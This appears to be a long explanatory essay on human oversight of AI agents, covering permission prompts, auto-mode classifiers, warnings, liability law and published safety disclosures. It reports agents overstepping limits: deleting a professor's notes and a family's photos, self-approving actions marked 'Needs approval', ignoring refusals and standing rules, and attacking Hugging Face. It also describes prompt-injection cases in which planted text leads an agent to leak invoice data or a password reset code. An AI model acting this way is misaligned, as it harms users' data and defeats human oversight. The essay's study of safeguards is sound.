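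The new display helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, and the increase was largest when they were mistaken. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks beside completed requirements may be partly responsible, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had checked something, the participant saw a tick.

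Each study had only 12 people, so a larger trial might well find that the display improves accuracy or reduces it. The task was also easier than everyday supervision in one respect, because participants only had to look for errors. Several said they wouldn't put in the same effort in daily life.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more people have become less careful than said so. In the Li experiment, claims like these did not predict who caught problems.

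In the survey, 77% of developers looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it works only if developers can see the risk from the prompt, and a request to run a script may not show it.

Practitioners learned what their agents did mainly by watching them and reviewing the results. Although 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 63% sometimes doubted whether the agents were doing what they claimed. More information might not settle those doubts, because 42% sometimes skipped the agent's written reasoning due to time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Permanent records of what the agent had done, which 58% wanted, could still be useful after a failure, when someone has a reason to read them.

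Refusing an action doesn't always prevent what the person objected to, either. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging a program with OpenAI's Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. A person who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that needs the password. The agent may assume the refusal covers only the file when the person meant it more broadly.

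### Rules set in advance

If people can't judge hundreds of separate actions, they might do better by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

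One group of participants approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the participant was asked |
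|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 60% | 40% |
| A model, with doubtful actions referred to the participant | 54% | 46% |
| The participant's own rules | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. None of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" would have blocked every excess action without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know what the tasks would require when they set the rule, and postponing the decision may have seemed prudent. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

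Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which some travellers would welcome. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk. But the study shows that asking people for approval offers little protection if they tend to agree, and that feeling in control doesn't reliably mean they are safe.

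In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action refused 60% of the excess ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Yan used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The participants and actions also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the wording mattered. But the results suggest that people can refuse a fair number of unwanted actions when the requests are few and easy to understand.

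Developers also write rules for the agent itself, in a file of standing instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined such security rules for Claude Code and estimated that at most 16.6% had a matching built-in control that could enforce them. The true share is probably much lower, because the study's classifier often counted a match where human reviewers found none. "Never commit secrets", for example, has no matching control because the permission settings don't inspect what a file contains. Such a rule works only if the model follows it, and the agent at PocketOS did not.

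### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic released a preview of auto mode in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a person still start in manual mode, as do sessions that use a configuration for American health data.

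From late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same subscriptions, so the change reached people who may never have used a coding tool. Before these changes, the typical Claude Code user approved or refused individual actions. In auto mode, the user is closer to an observer (L5 on the autonomy scale).

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, while a classifier checks riskier steps, such as running commands and reaching the internet. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks the flagged actions. In a March test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the second pass cut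 the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists other actions that still need a person's approval, such as commands recognised as deleting critical folders and the use of any tool the user has set an "ask" rule for.

### The case for automatic review

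The best argument for the change is that most people were not really carrying out the check it replaces. A classifier doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The experiment had flaws, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Automatic review can also keep people from turning off all protection. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a software engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had already begun building a tool that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, but the problem they describe matches the settings data. Anthropic staff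 also told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

Blocking a dangerous action is also safer than recognising the danger and asking the user about it. In Yan's study, the model asked participants about all seven excess actions, and they approved 46% of them.

### The case against

Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for the minority who read every prompt carefully, and says that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. When auto mode is the default, people doing delicate work may not realise that they should change it.

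The classifier also lacks information that the user may have, because it receives only the request and the proposed action. A professor, for example, knows whether a folder holds the only copy of the syllabus. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, which only the user could have confirmed or denied.

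Automatic review can also be hard to see. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June and found that the agents often forced users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. When the researchers selected "Needs approval" for a tool in the Claude chatbot, Claude sometimes approved its own actions anyway, including creating an email draft. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Code's auto mode is more open, since users can switch it off, but someone who never sees a prompt may not know they have a choice.

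Without permission prompts, users also lose a way of learning what an agent does. Newcomers who see the prompts learn that the agent can run commands, delete files or go online, even if they approve each request without much thought. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a Chinese-language tutorial, timwei (2026) describes using auto mode every day without being able to say what it was blocking. timwei found out only when it stopped Claude from searching the computer for saved passwords.

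No study has measured how much people learn from approval prompts, but they probably learn very little from the fiftieth. They may learn more from the first few, since Anthropic's testers were most attentive early on, and newcomers who start in auto mode don't see those. Requiring manual approval of every command would be a poor way to make up for that. It might be better to ask users to approve a plan for work that could destroy something, because a plan can describe in ordinary words which folders the agent will change and whether it will delete anything. At least some users seem to read plans already, since Claude Code's users reject nearly four in ten.

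## What makes a warning adequate

People can act on a warning only if they notice and understand it, and many who do both still carry on as before. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes earlier models of how warnings work as based on this sequence of noticing, understanding and responding. Under product law, it also matters whether the company should have removed the danger instead of warning about it. Together, these ideas suggest five conditions for an adequate warning.

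1. It reaches the person at risk.
2. It names the specific harm.
3. It comes while the person can still act on it.
4. The person understands it.
5. It concerns a danger that the company could not reasonably have designed out.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is a fair test case because it is short, true and easy to read. One way to judge it is by how much it would have helped William Baude before Claude deleted his syllabus and notes.

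### The conditions applied to a professor's notes

A warning below the chat box can reach the person who types the request, but not everyone the agent's actions affect. A professor working on his own files could see it, but not a colleague who keeps an exam paper in the same shared folder and has never opened the agent. A retailer's customers wouldn't see it either when an agent handles their refunds. Even the person typing may not notice the warning. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only about a quarter of the people who got a single disclaimer at the start noticed it.

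The warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't specify a harm. Someone used to chatbots will probably think of false statements, so a careful professor might read it and decide to check the new page numbers, which wouldn't prevent the loss of the syllabus. "This agent may delete files you did not mention, and you may be unable to restore them" would be more useful because it suggests copying the folder first.

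The sentence is always on the screen, so it is never late, but it doesn't signal when danger arises. A warning when Baude sent the request would have given him time to make a copy. He was reportedly at lunch, so a warning just before the deletion would have helped only if the software had waited for him to return. Claude's message after the deletion came too late to be a warning. For an agent that runs unattended, the last good time to warn someone may be during setup, before anyone knows which unusual request will cause trouble.

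Readers may understand the words of a warning but lack the background knowledge to see how it applies to them. A professor might read that an agent can delete files and feel safe because an online service keeps a second copy of their files, without knowing that such services usually copy deletions too. A warning about deletion would work better if it explained what counts as a backup.

The last condition is that the warning does not replace a safer design the company could reasonably have provided. An explanatory paragraph in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Similarly, under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a safer design is generally preferable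 to a warning when the company can reasonably provide one. An agent's scaffold could, for example, move files to a holding folder instead of erasing them. The earlier file versions saved by Dropbox gave Baude much the same protection.

A warning that fails this condition may still be worth reading. Users are better off knowing, for example, that an agent has no holding folder. The warning is inadequate in the sense that the company needs to do more than give it.

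These conditions can also conflict. A company that wants to be specific has many harms to name, and a reader given a list of 40 cannot tell which one matters today. If the company gives a separate warning before every risky action, the warnings become permission prompts, which people stop reading. The company therefore has to choose a few dangers to warn about, which requires knowing which failures are common or severe.

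### Do general warnings change what people do?

Research on older software gives little reason to rely on routine warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises three such studies. A 2010 field experiment found that people accepted consent requests with little thought when the requests looked like familiar legal text. A 2012 study of Android phones found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions shown when they installed an app. More encouragingly, a large 2013 field study of web browsers found that the effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design.

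Experiments on AI disclaimers have had mixed results. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites some studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less likely to rely too heavily on AI, and others in which experienced users often ignored them.

In a small study, Todkar tested whether the position of a disclaimer matters. The 52 participants rated short paragraphs of financial, medical or AI-related information, giving 378 sets of ratings. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant.

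These ratings are poor evidence either way. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so they cannot have been reporting its effect accurately. One participant in the study said they felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Li and colleagues likewise found that warnings often raised trust among people who missed the problem.

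*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured what people believed and intended after a warning. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic, which here meant treating whatever the user had done as reasonable. Each group saw either one of three warnings in a banner above the chat or no banner.

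| Banner | Effect on people's view of the chatbot | Effect on people's view of their conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | None detected | None detected |
| It may also agree with users who are wrong | Slightly lower trust | None detected |
| This has also harmed people's relationships and well-being | Slightly lower trust | None detected |

The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They also made people a little less likely to want to use it again. But the warnings left people about as sure that they had been right in the conflict, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

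The study can't quite rule out a small benefit. Its results for the specific warnings are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting. Flattery may also be unusually hard to resist, because it changes how people feel about themselves. Heeding a warning that an agent may delete files is simpler. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about mistakes are similarly limited.

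Their results still give good reason to judge warnings by what people do afterwards. If a professor trusts an agent a little less after a warning but still gives it the only copy of the syllabus, the warning hasn't helped.

### Approval requests that state consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested a more specific kind of warning, which explains the effect of an action just before the user approves it. In one example, a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains planted text that leads the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor.

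The request looks fine because the user wants the agent to send the auditor a file, and the file's name is unremarkable. Sending it breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, which an ordinary permission prompt doesn't show.

The researchers designed a display that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and shows how the earlier steps are relevant to the action. In the example, it includes the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The information comes from a separate record of the agent's actions, so it does not depend on the agent's account. The display leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

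To test it, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four displays. Each person approved or refused 12 proposed actions, half of which were harmful.

| What the display showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
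| These details, the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that it cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference where the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, with people approving 7 of 30 such actions with either display.

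The first two displays also left out the user's restriction. A real user would have written that restriction and might remember it, so people may gain less from seeing it again than the experiment suggests. It may well help in a long session, when they no longer clearly remember an instruction from the morning.

The display would face a harder test in daily use, where harmful actions are rare. The researchers also built a monitor to detect harmful actions. In one test, it caught 107 of 120 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless ones. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with those rates would wrongly flag about 42 harmless actions for each harmful one that occurred, and only about one alert in 48 would concern a real danger. Even specific, timely alerts could cause the same fatigue as permission prompts.

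Blocking the actions worked better than any of the displays. Without the monitor, two agents running on small, freely available models carried out 52 and 58 harmful actions in 120 attacks each. When the monitor could block actions by itself, they carried out 6 and 7, and each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the record of the agent's actions was incomplete and the monitor blocked everything it could not assess, agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. Whether a company can reasonably remove a danger through design depends partly on how much of an agent's activity its software can observe.

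### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), often called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if the customer only uses it over the internet, but the directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

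An agent already on the market generally stays under the old rules, which date from 1985 and left it unclear whether software was a product. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the change, so a large enough update can bring an agent under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can legitimately expect. Failure to warn is not a separate ground for a claim, but courts have to consider labelling and instructions among other factors. A missing warning can therefore help show that an agent is defective. A clear warning can affect what people expect from an agent, but an agent that is still unsafe despite the warning is defective.

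Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse. The directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who approves the eightieth permission prompt without reading it looks like a close parallel, although courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules. If they accept the parallel, the fact that the user clicked "approve" would not be enough to defend the company.

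A warning can still affect compensation, which courts may reduce if the injured person was also at fault, for instance if they read a clear warning, switched off every safeguard and ran the agent on the only copy of a photo collection. A warning can also weaken the company's defence. The company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would be hard to use for a danger described in its own manual. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude its liability under the directive.

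A defect in an agent could be very hard to prove, because even the developer may not know why the agent deleted a folder. The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Courts must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption, but claimants do not have to explain how the AI works internally.

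These rules are generous to claimants, but they cover only some kinds of loss.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's only copy of the lecture notes | No | It excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately |
| A family's only copy of its photographs | Yes | It covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of restoring it |
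| Photographs that the family restores at no cost | Usually no | There may be no material loss to compensate |
| A non-refundable flight on the wrong day | No | It excludes purely financial loss |
| Private messages sent to a stranger | Not by itself | It leaves breaches of privacy to other laws |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, includes a case on the private side of this line. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov said that he had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary files. It instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, which Apple's support staff helped him recover. If the photographs had been permanently lost in Europe under the new rules, the family could have had a claim. A European professor whose lecture notes were deleted in the same way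 could not have used the directive, but might have had a claim under a contract or another national law.

The EU had also planned a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* points out that the product rules' coverage of software then became more important.

### Duties to inform and limits on exaggeration

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The professor already knew the system was an AI, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner saying so had no detectable effect.

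The Act's more useful information duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. These duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. An agent that tidies folders or books holidays would not normally count as high-risk.

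The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold AI phone agents to small businesses, over its claims about how much those businesses would earn and whether they could get refunds.

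Such cases discourage companies from promising too much, but they have less effect on companies that say little. American law can also treat leaving out an important fact as deceptive, so an agent's seller might have to disclose a serious danger that contradicts the impression its advertising gives. This falls well short of a general duty to publish how often an agent fails.

State laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mainly address catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose. Neither law would require a company to tell users how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file.

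California has also sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's case concerns how OpenAI built and contained its agents. A warning to OpenAI's users would not have protected Hugging Face, which had not chosen to run the agents.

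### Who answers for what an agent says and does?

The best-known decision on this question concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

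In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This occurs when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate and a customer loses money by reasonably relying on them. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

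Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

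The tribunal's treatment of the correct information is more relevant to warnings. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the true policy, so Moffatt could have learned with one click that the answer was wrong. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. By that reasoning, a company can't rely on accurate information elsewhere to correct what its agent has told someone.

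The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply them, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline. The tribunal also did not consider whether an "AI can make mistakes" notice beside the chat would have made it unreasonable for Moffatt to believe the answer. Because the chatbot only gave information, it did not address agents that might buy the tickets themselves.

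Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has since applied a similar principle to agents' actions. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A retailer whose agent wrongly refuses a refund therefore cannot send the customer to the developer. Businesses must not overstate what an agent can do, and the guidance tells them to test it, check its work regularly and fix problems quickly. Breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

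Under the guidance, a service that uses an agent to find cheap deals, for example, should clearly disclose how much of the market it has searched and any particular limitations in the results. This is more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because it is specific enough to act on. A customer who learns that the agent has checked only four insurers can check others.

The CMA's approach is still mostly advisory. *Custobots and consumer law*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, notes that the regulator has concentrated on research and guidance while the technology develops. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a joint paper by the CMA and three other British regulators (together the DRCF), is meant to encourage debate and does not set new rules.

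Responsibility is harder to assign when a person's own agent harms somebody else, for example by sending a false accusation to a neighbour's employer. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that one in seven people in Britain fear an agent could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame its designer. But TechRadar warns that the user could be held responsible.

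Users may be responsible for purchases their agents make. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which software can form a contract for someone who has not reviewed the terms. A user whose agent orders 50 chairs instead of 5 may therefore have trouble arguing that there was no contract, though the seller's returns policy or another law may help. Whether the developer owes the user compensation is a separate question.

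For harm that the EU's directive covers, both the model's developer and the company that built the agent can be liable for the whole loss if a defective model makes the agent defective. The injured person doesn't have to work out which company was more to blame, and the companies can settle between themselves who pays.

### Do warnings shift the blame to users?

A warning costs a company almost nothing to write, and after an accident the company can use it to argue that the user should have been more careful. If that argument succeeds, the company has less reason to spend money on a safer scaffold. The user then bears the loss, despite being unable to inspect the model, never having seen reports of other users' accidents, and having had no way to change the design. Air Canada made a somewhat similar argument when it pointed to correct information that Moffatt could have found.

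The EU's rule that a warning cannot make a defective product safe largely answers this objection for the losses the directive covers. The rule doesn't help the professor, because the directive excludes lecture notes. The objection is strongest in cases like the professor's, where a company's terms and warnings may have more influence on who pays.

But companies can't design out every danger, because some depend on facts that only the user knows, such as whether a folder has a copy elsewhere, whether a client has asked never to be emailed, or whether two people at the same firm have the same name. More testing by the developer would not reveal these facts.

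The study by Hossain and colleagues shows how much such facts can matter. When their monitor had the user's own restriction to compare against, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. Without the restriction, it looked only for actions that seemed sensitive in general, and it caught 30 of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 of the harmless actions.

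This reply supports asking specific questions more than it supports general disclaimers. If the danger depends on whether a folder has a copy, the software can ask before it deletes anything, whereas "AI can make mistakes" leaves the user to work out which fact is important. A specific question also makes it fairer to hold the user responsible for the answer. A user who wrongly says there is another copy has contributed to the loss, but if the user says there is none and the agent deletes the folder anyway, the company can hardly blame the user.

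Good design can also make some of these facts unimportant. If deleted files stay in a holding folder for 30 days, the agent does not need to know which of them were the only copies. That won't suit a lawyer who has to destroy a former client's records and needs them gone. A holding folder also can't undo the sending of an email once somebody has read it.

A warning or a question is therefore easiest to justify when the software cannot undo the action and the harm depends on the user's circumstances. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) similarly suggests that an agent managing a household's shopping and finances should always get confirmation before high-risk actions. It also calls for clear rules on liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions, because a customer can't confirm an action that the agent never asked about.

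## What developers and deploying companies tell people

Companies may describe an agent's limits on a launch page or settings screen, or in a help article, the terms of service or a system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model or agent and what risks it found). Someone trying an agent for the first time may well see the launch page and a settings screen but is much less likely to open a system card, so where a company puts a warning matters almost as much as whether it writes one.

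*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the fullest survey of what companies publish about their agents, but it doesn't cover how many users see any of that information.

### How the researchers built the Index

Staufer and colleagues used AI search tools to find 95 candidate products, compared their list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products. Thirty products met their test for an agent and their other criteria. Each had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. It also had to be important, which meant that it attracted at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, came from a company worth at least $1 billion, or came from a developer prominent in AI, such as a signatory of an international safety commitment.

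Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information about each product, or 1,350 in total. Each researcher completed one category of fields for all 30 products, which helped keep the standard consistent. At least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public material available by 31 December 2025.

Eight of the 45 fields covered safety: safeguards, containment, the risks the company had assessed, its own safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for people who report security flaws, and known incidents. A test of the language model alone generally did not count as a test of the agent.

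### What companies had published

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Their counts for particular kinds of information were as follows.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
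| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. The Index's entry for Claude Code refers to the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. In a case study, the researchers name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

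According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but only four of those 13 disclosed any safety tests of the agent itself. Leon Staufer, who led the project, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on top. This gap is serious because the scaffold, the software around the model, contributed to more failures than the model did in the reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected.

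How much a company published depended heavily on the kind of product it sold.

| Kind of product | Safety fields with no information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company workflow agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat assistants with tools | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The most thorough reporting came from large AI companies. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one. Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous agents in the Index, had no published safety tests of its own, although Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against planted text. Only one of the five Chinese products had a published safety framework, though the companies behind the other four may have had unpublished ones.

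Large AI companies have an advantage here because they already test each new model and can extend those tests to an agent. Companies that sell workflow platforms mostly present safety as data security and compliance with standards, perhaps because corporate buyers ask about those.

The Index's figures have changed slightly since the University of Cambridge announced them in February 2026. Browser agents then had the largest share of missing safety information, at 64%, just ahead of workflow agents at 63%. A later revision reversed that order, so the difference between the two is too small to mean much. Chat assistants had clearly less missing information in both versions.

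### What an empty field means

An empty field means that the researchers found no public information. The company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results to itself, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The researchers did not test the products, so a safeguard they recorded may work badly. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

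Some of the 135 gaps may be good news, since an empty incident field may mean that nothing has gone wrong. The researchers found known incidents or reported security concerns for only eight products. A filled field isn't always reassuring, because a developer can fill the benchmark field with evidence of what its agent can do. The separate counts for internal results and outside testing are therefore more informative than the total.

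The paper also has small inconsistencies. It leaves Claude Code out of the three products it names as having documented third-party testing, but its entry for Claude Code lists an outside test of resistance to attacks. An error of one or two in the count would not change the overall finding.

These limits weaken the Index as evidence of how safe agents are. They matter less for judging what companies have told people. An unpublished test may well have made an agent safer, but customers can't use it to choose between agents or decide which files to keep out of an agent's reach.

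The 2025 AI Agent Index is still the latest edition. Staufer and colleagues published it in the proceedings of a June 2026 conference, and its website still lists the same 30 products. At least two of those have since been discontinued. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent* describes that agent, one of the few with its own system card, as "no longer available" and directs people to its successor, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also shut down its Atlas browser in August 2026, according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*.

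### What OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's July 2026 launch page, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, describes an agent that can work for hours across a person's apps and files, even while they are away from the computer. OpenAI repeatedly assures readers that they stay in control. It says that they decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval, and that an automatic reviewer checks important actions.

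The only harm OpenAI names on the page is "unauthorized sharing of sensitive information", in a passage for organisations. The page doesn't mention deleted files, wrong results or planted text, but it recommends starting with "a task you already know well", which makes a wrong result easier to recognise.

OpenAI gives a much clearer warning in the settings of the desktop app. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes three permission levels. By default, the agent can read and edit files in its own workspace but must ask before doing anything else. At the next level, an AI reviewer decides when the agent needs to ask. The last level, full access, lets the agent edit any file and run commands without approval, which OpenAI warns "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour".

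That warning is well placed because it reaches people just before they take the risk. It also mentions data loss. It would be even more useful if it told people to copy their files first.

ChatGPT Work can also use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and can sign in to websites. In its help article *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that the agent will ask before taking a step that is hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as a payment. OpenAI also says that it tests for "prompt injection, phishing, and unintended actions" and that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". The article doesn't explain what prompt injection is.

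The help article for the retired ChatGPT agent did this better. In its example, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and email. The agent comes across a malicious comment online with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to an attacker's website. Even a reader who has never heard of prompt injection can see why an agent that reads email shouldn't also browse unfamiliar websites. OpenAI still has a separate page about prompt injection, with advice on limiting an agent's access, but a user would have to look for it.

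Help articles can also go out of date quickly. In an earlier version of the cloud browser article, OpenAI told people to use only public websites that didn't require signing in or paying. The current version allows both, and a sign-in stays active for later tasks until it expires. Someone who read only the earlier version would underestimate what the agent can now access.

### A frank statement that few users saw

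OpenAI has sometimes been very open about the risks, but not always where users would notice. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). But he wrote this in a lengthy social media post (Axios, *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns*, 2025) that most people who downloaded the browser probably never read.

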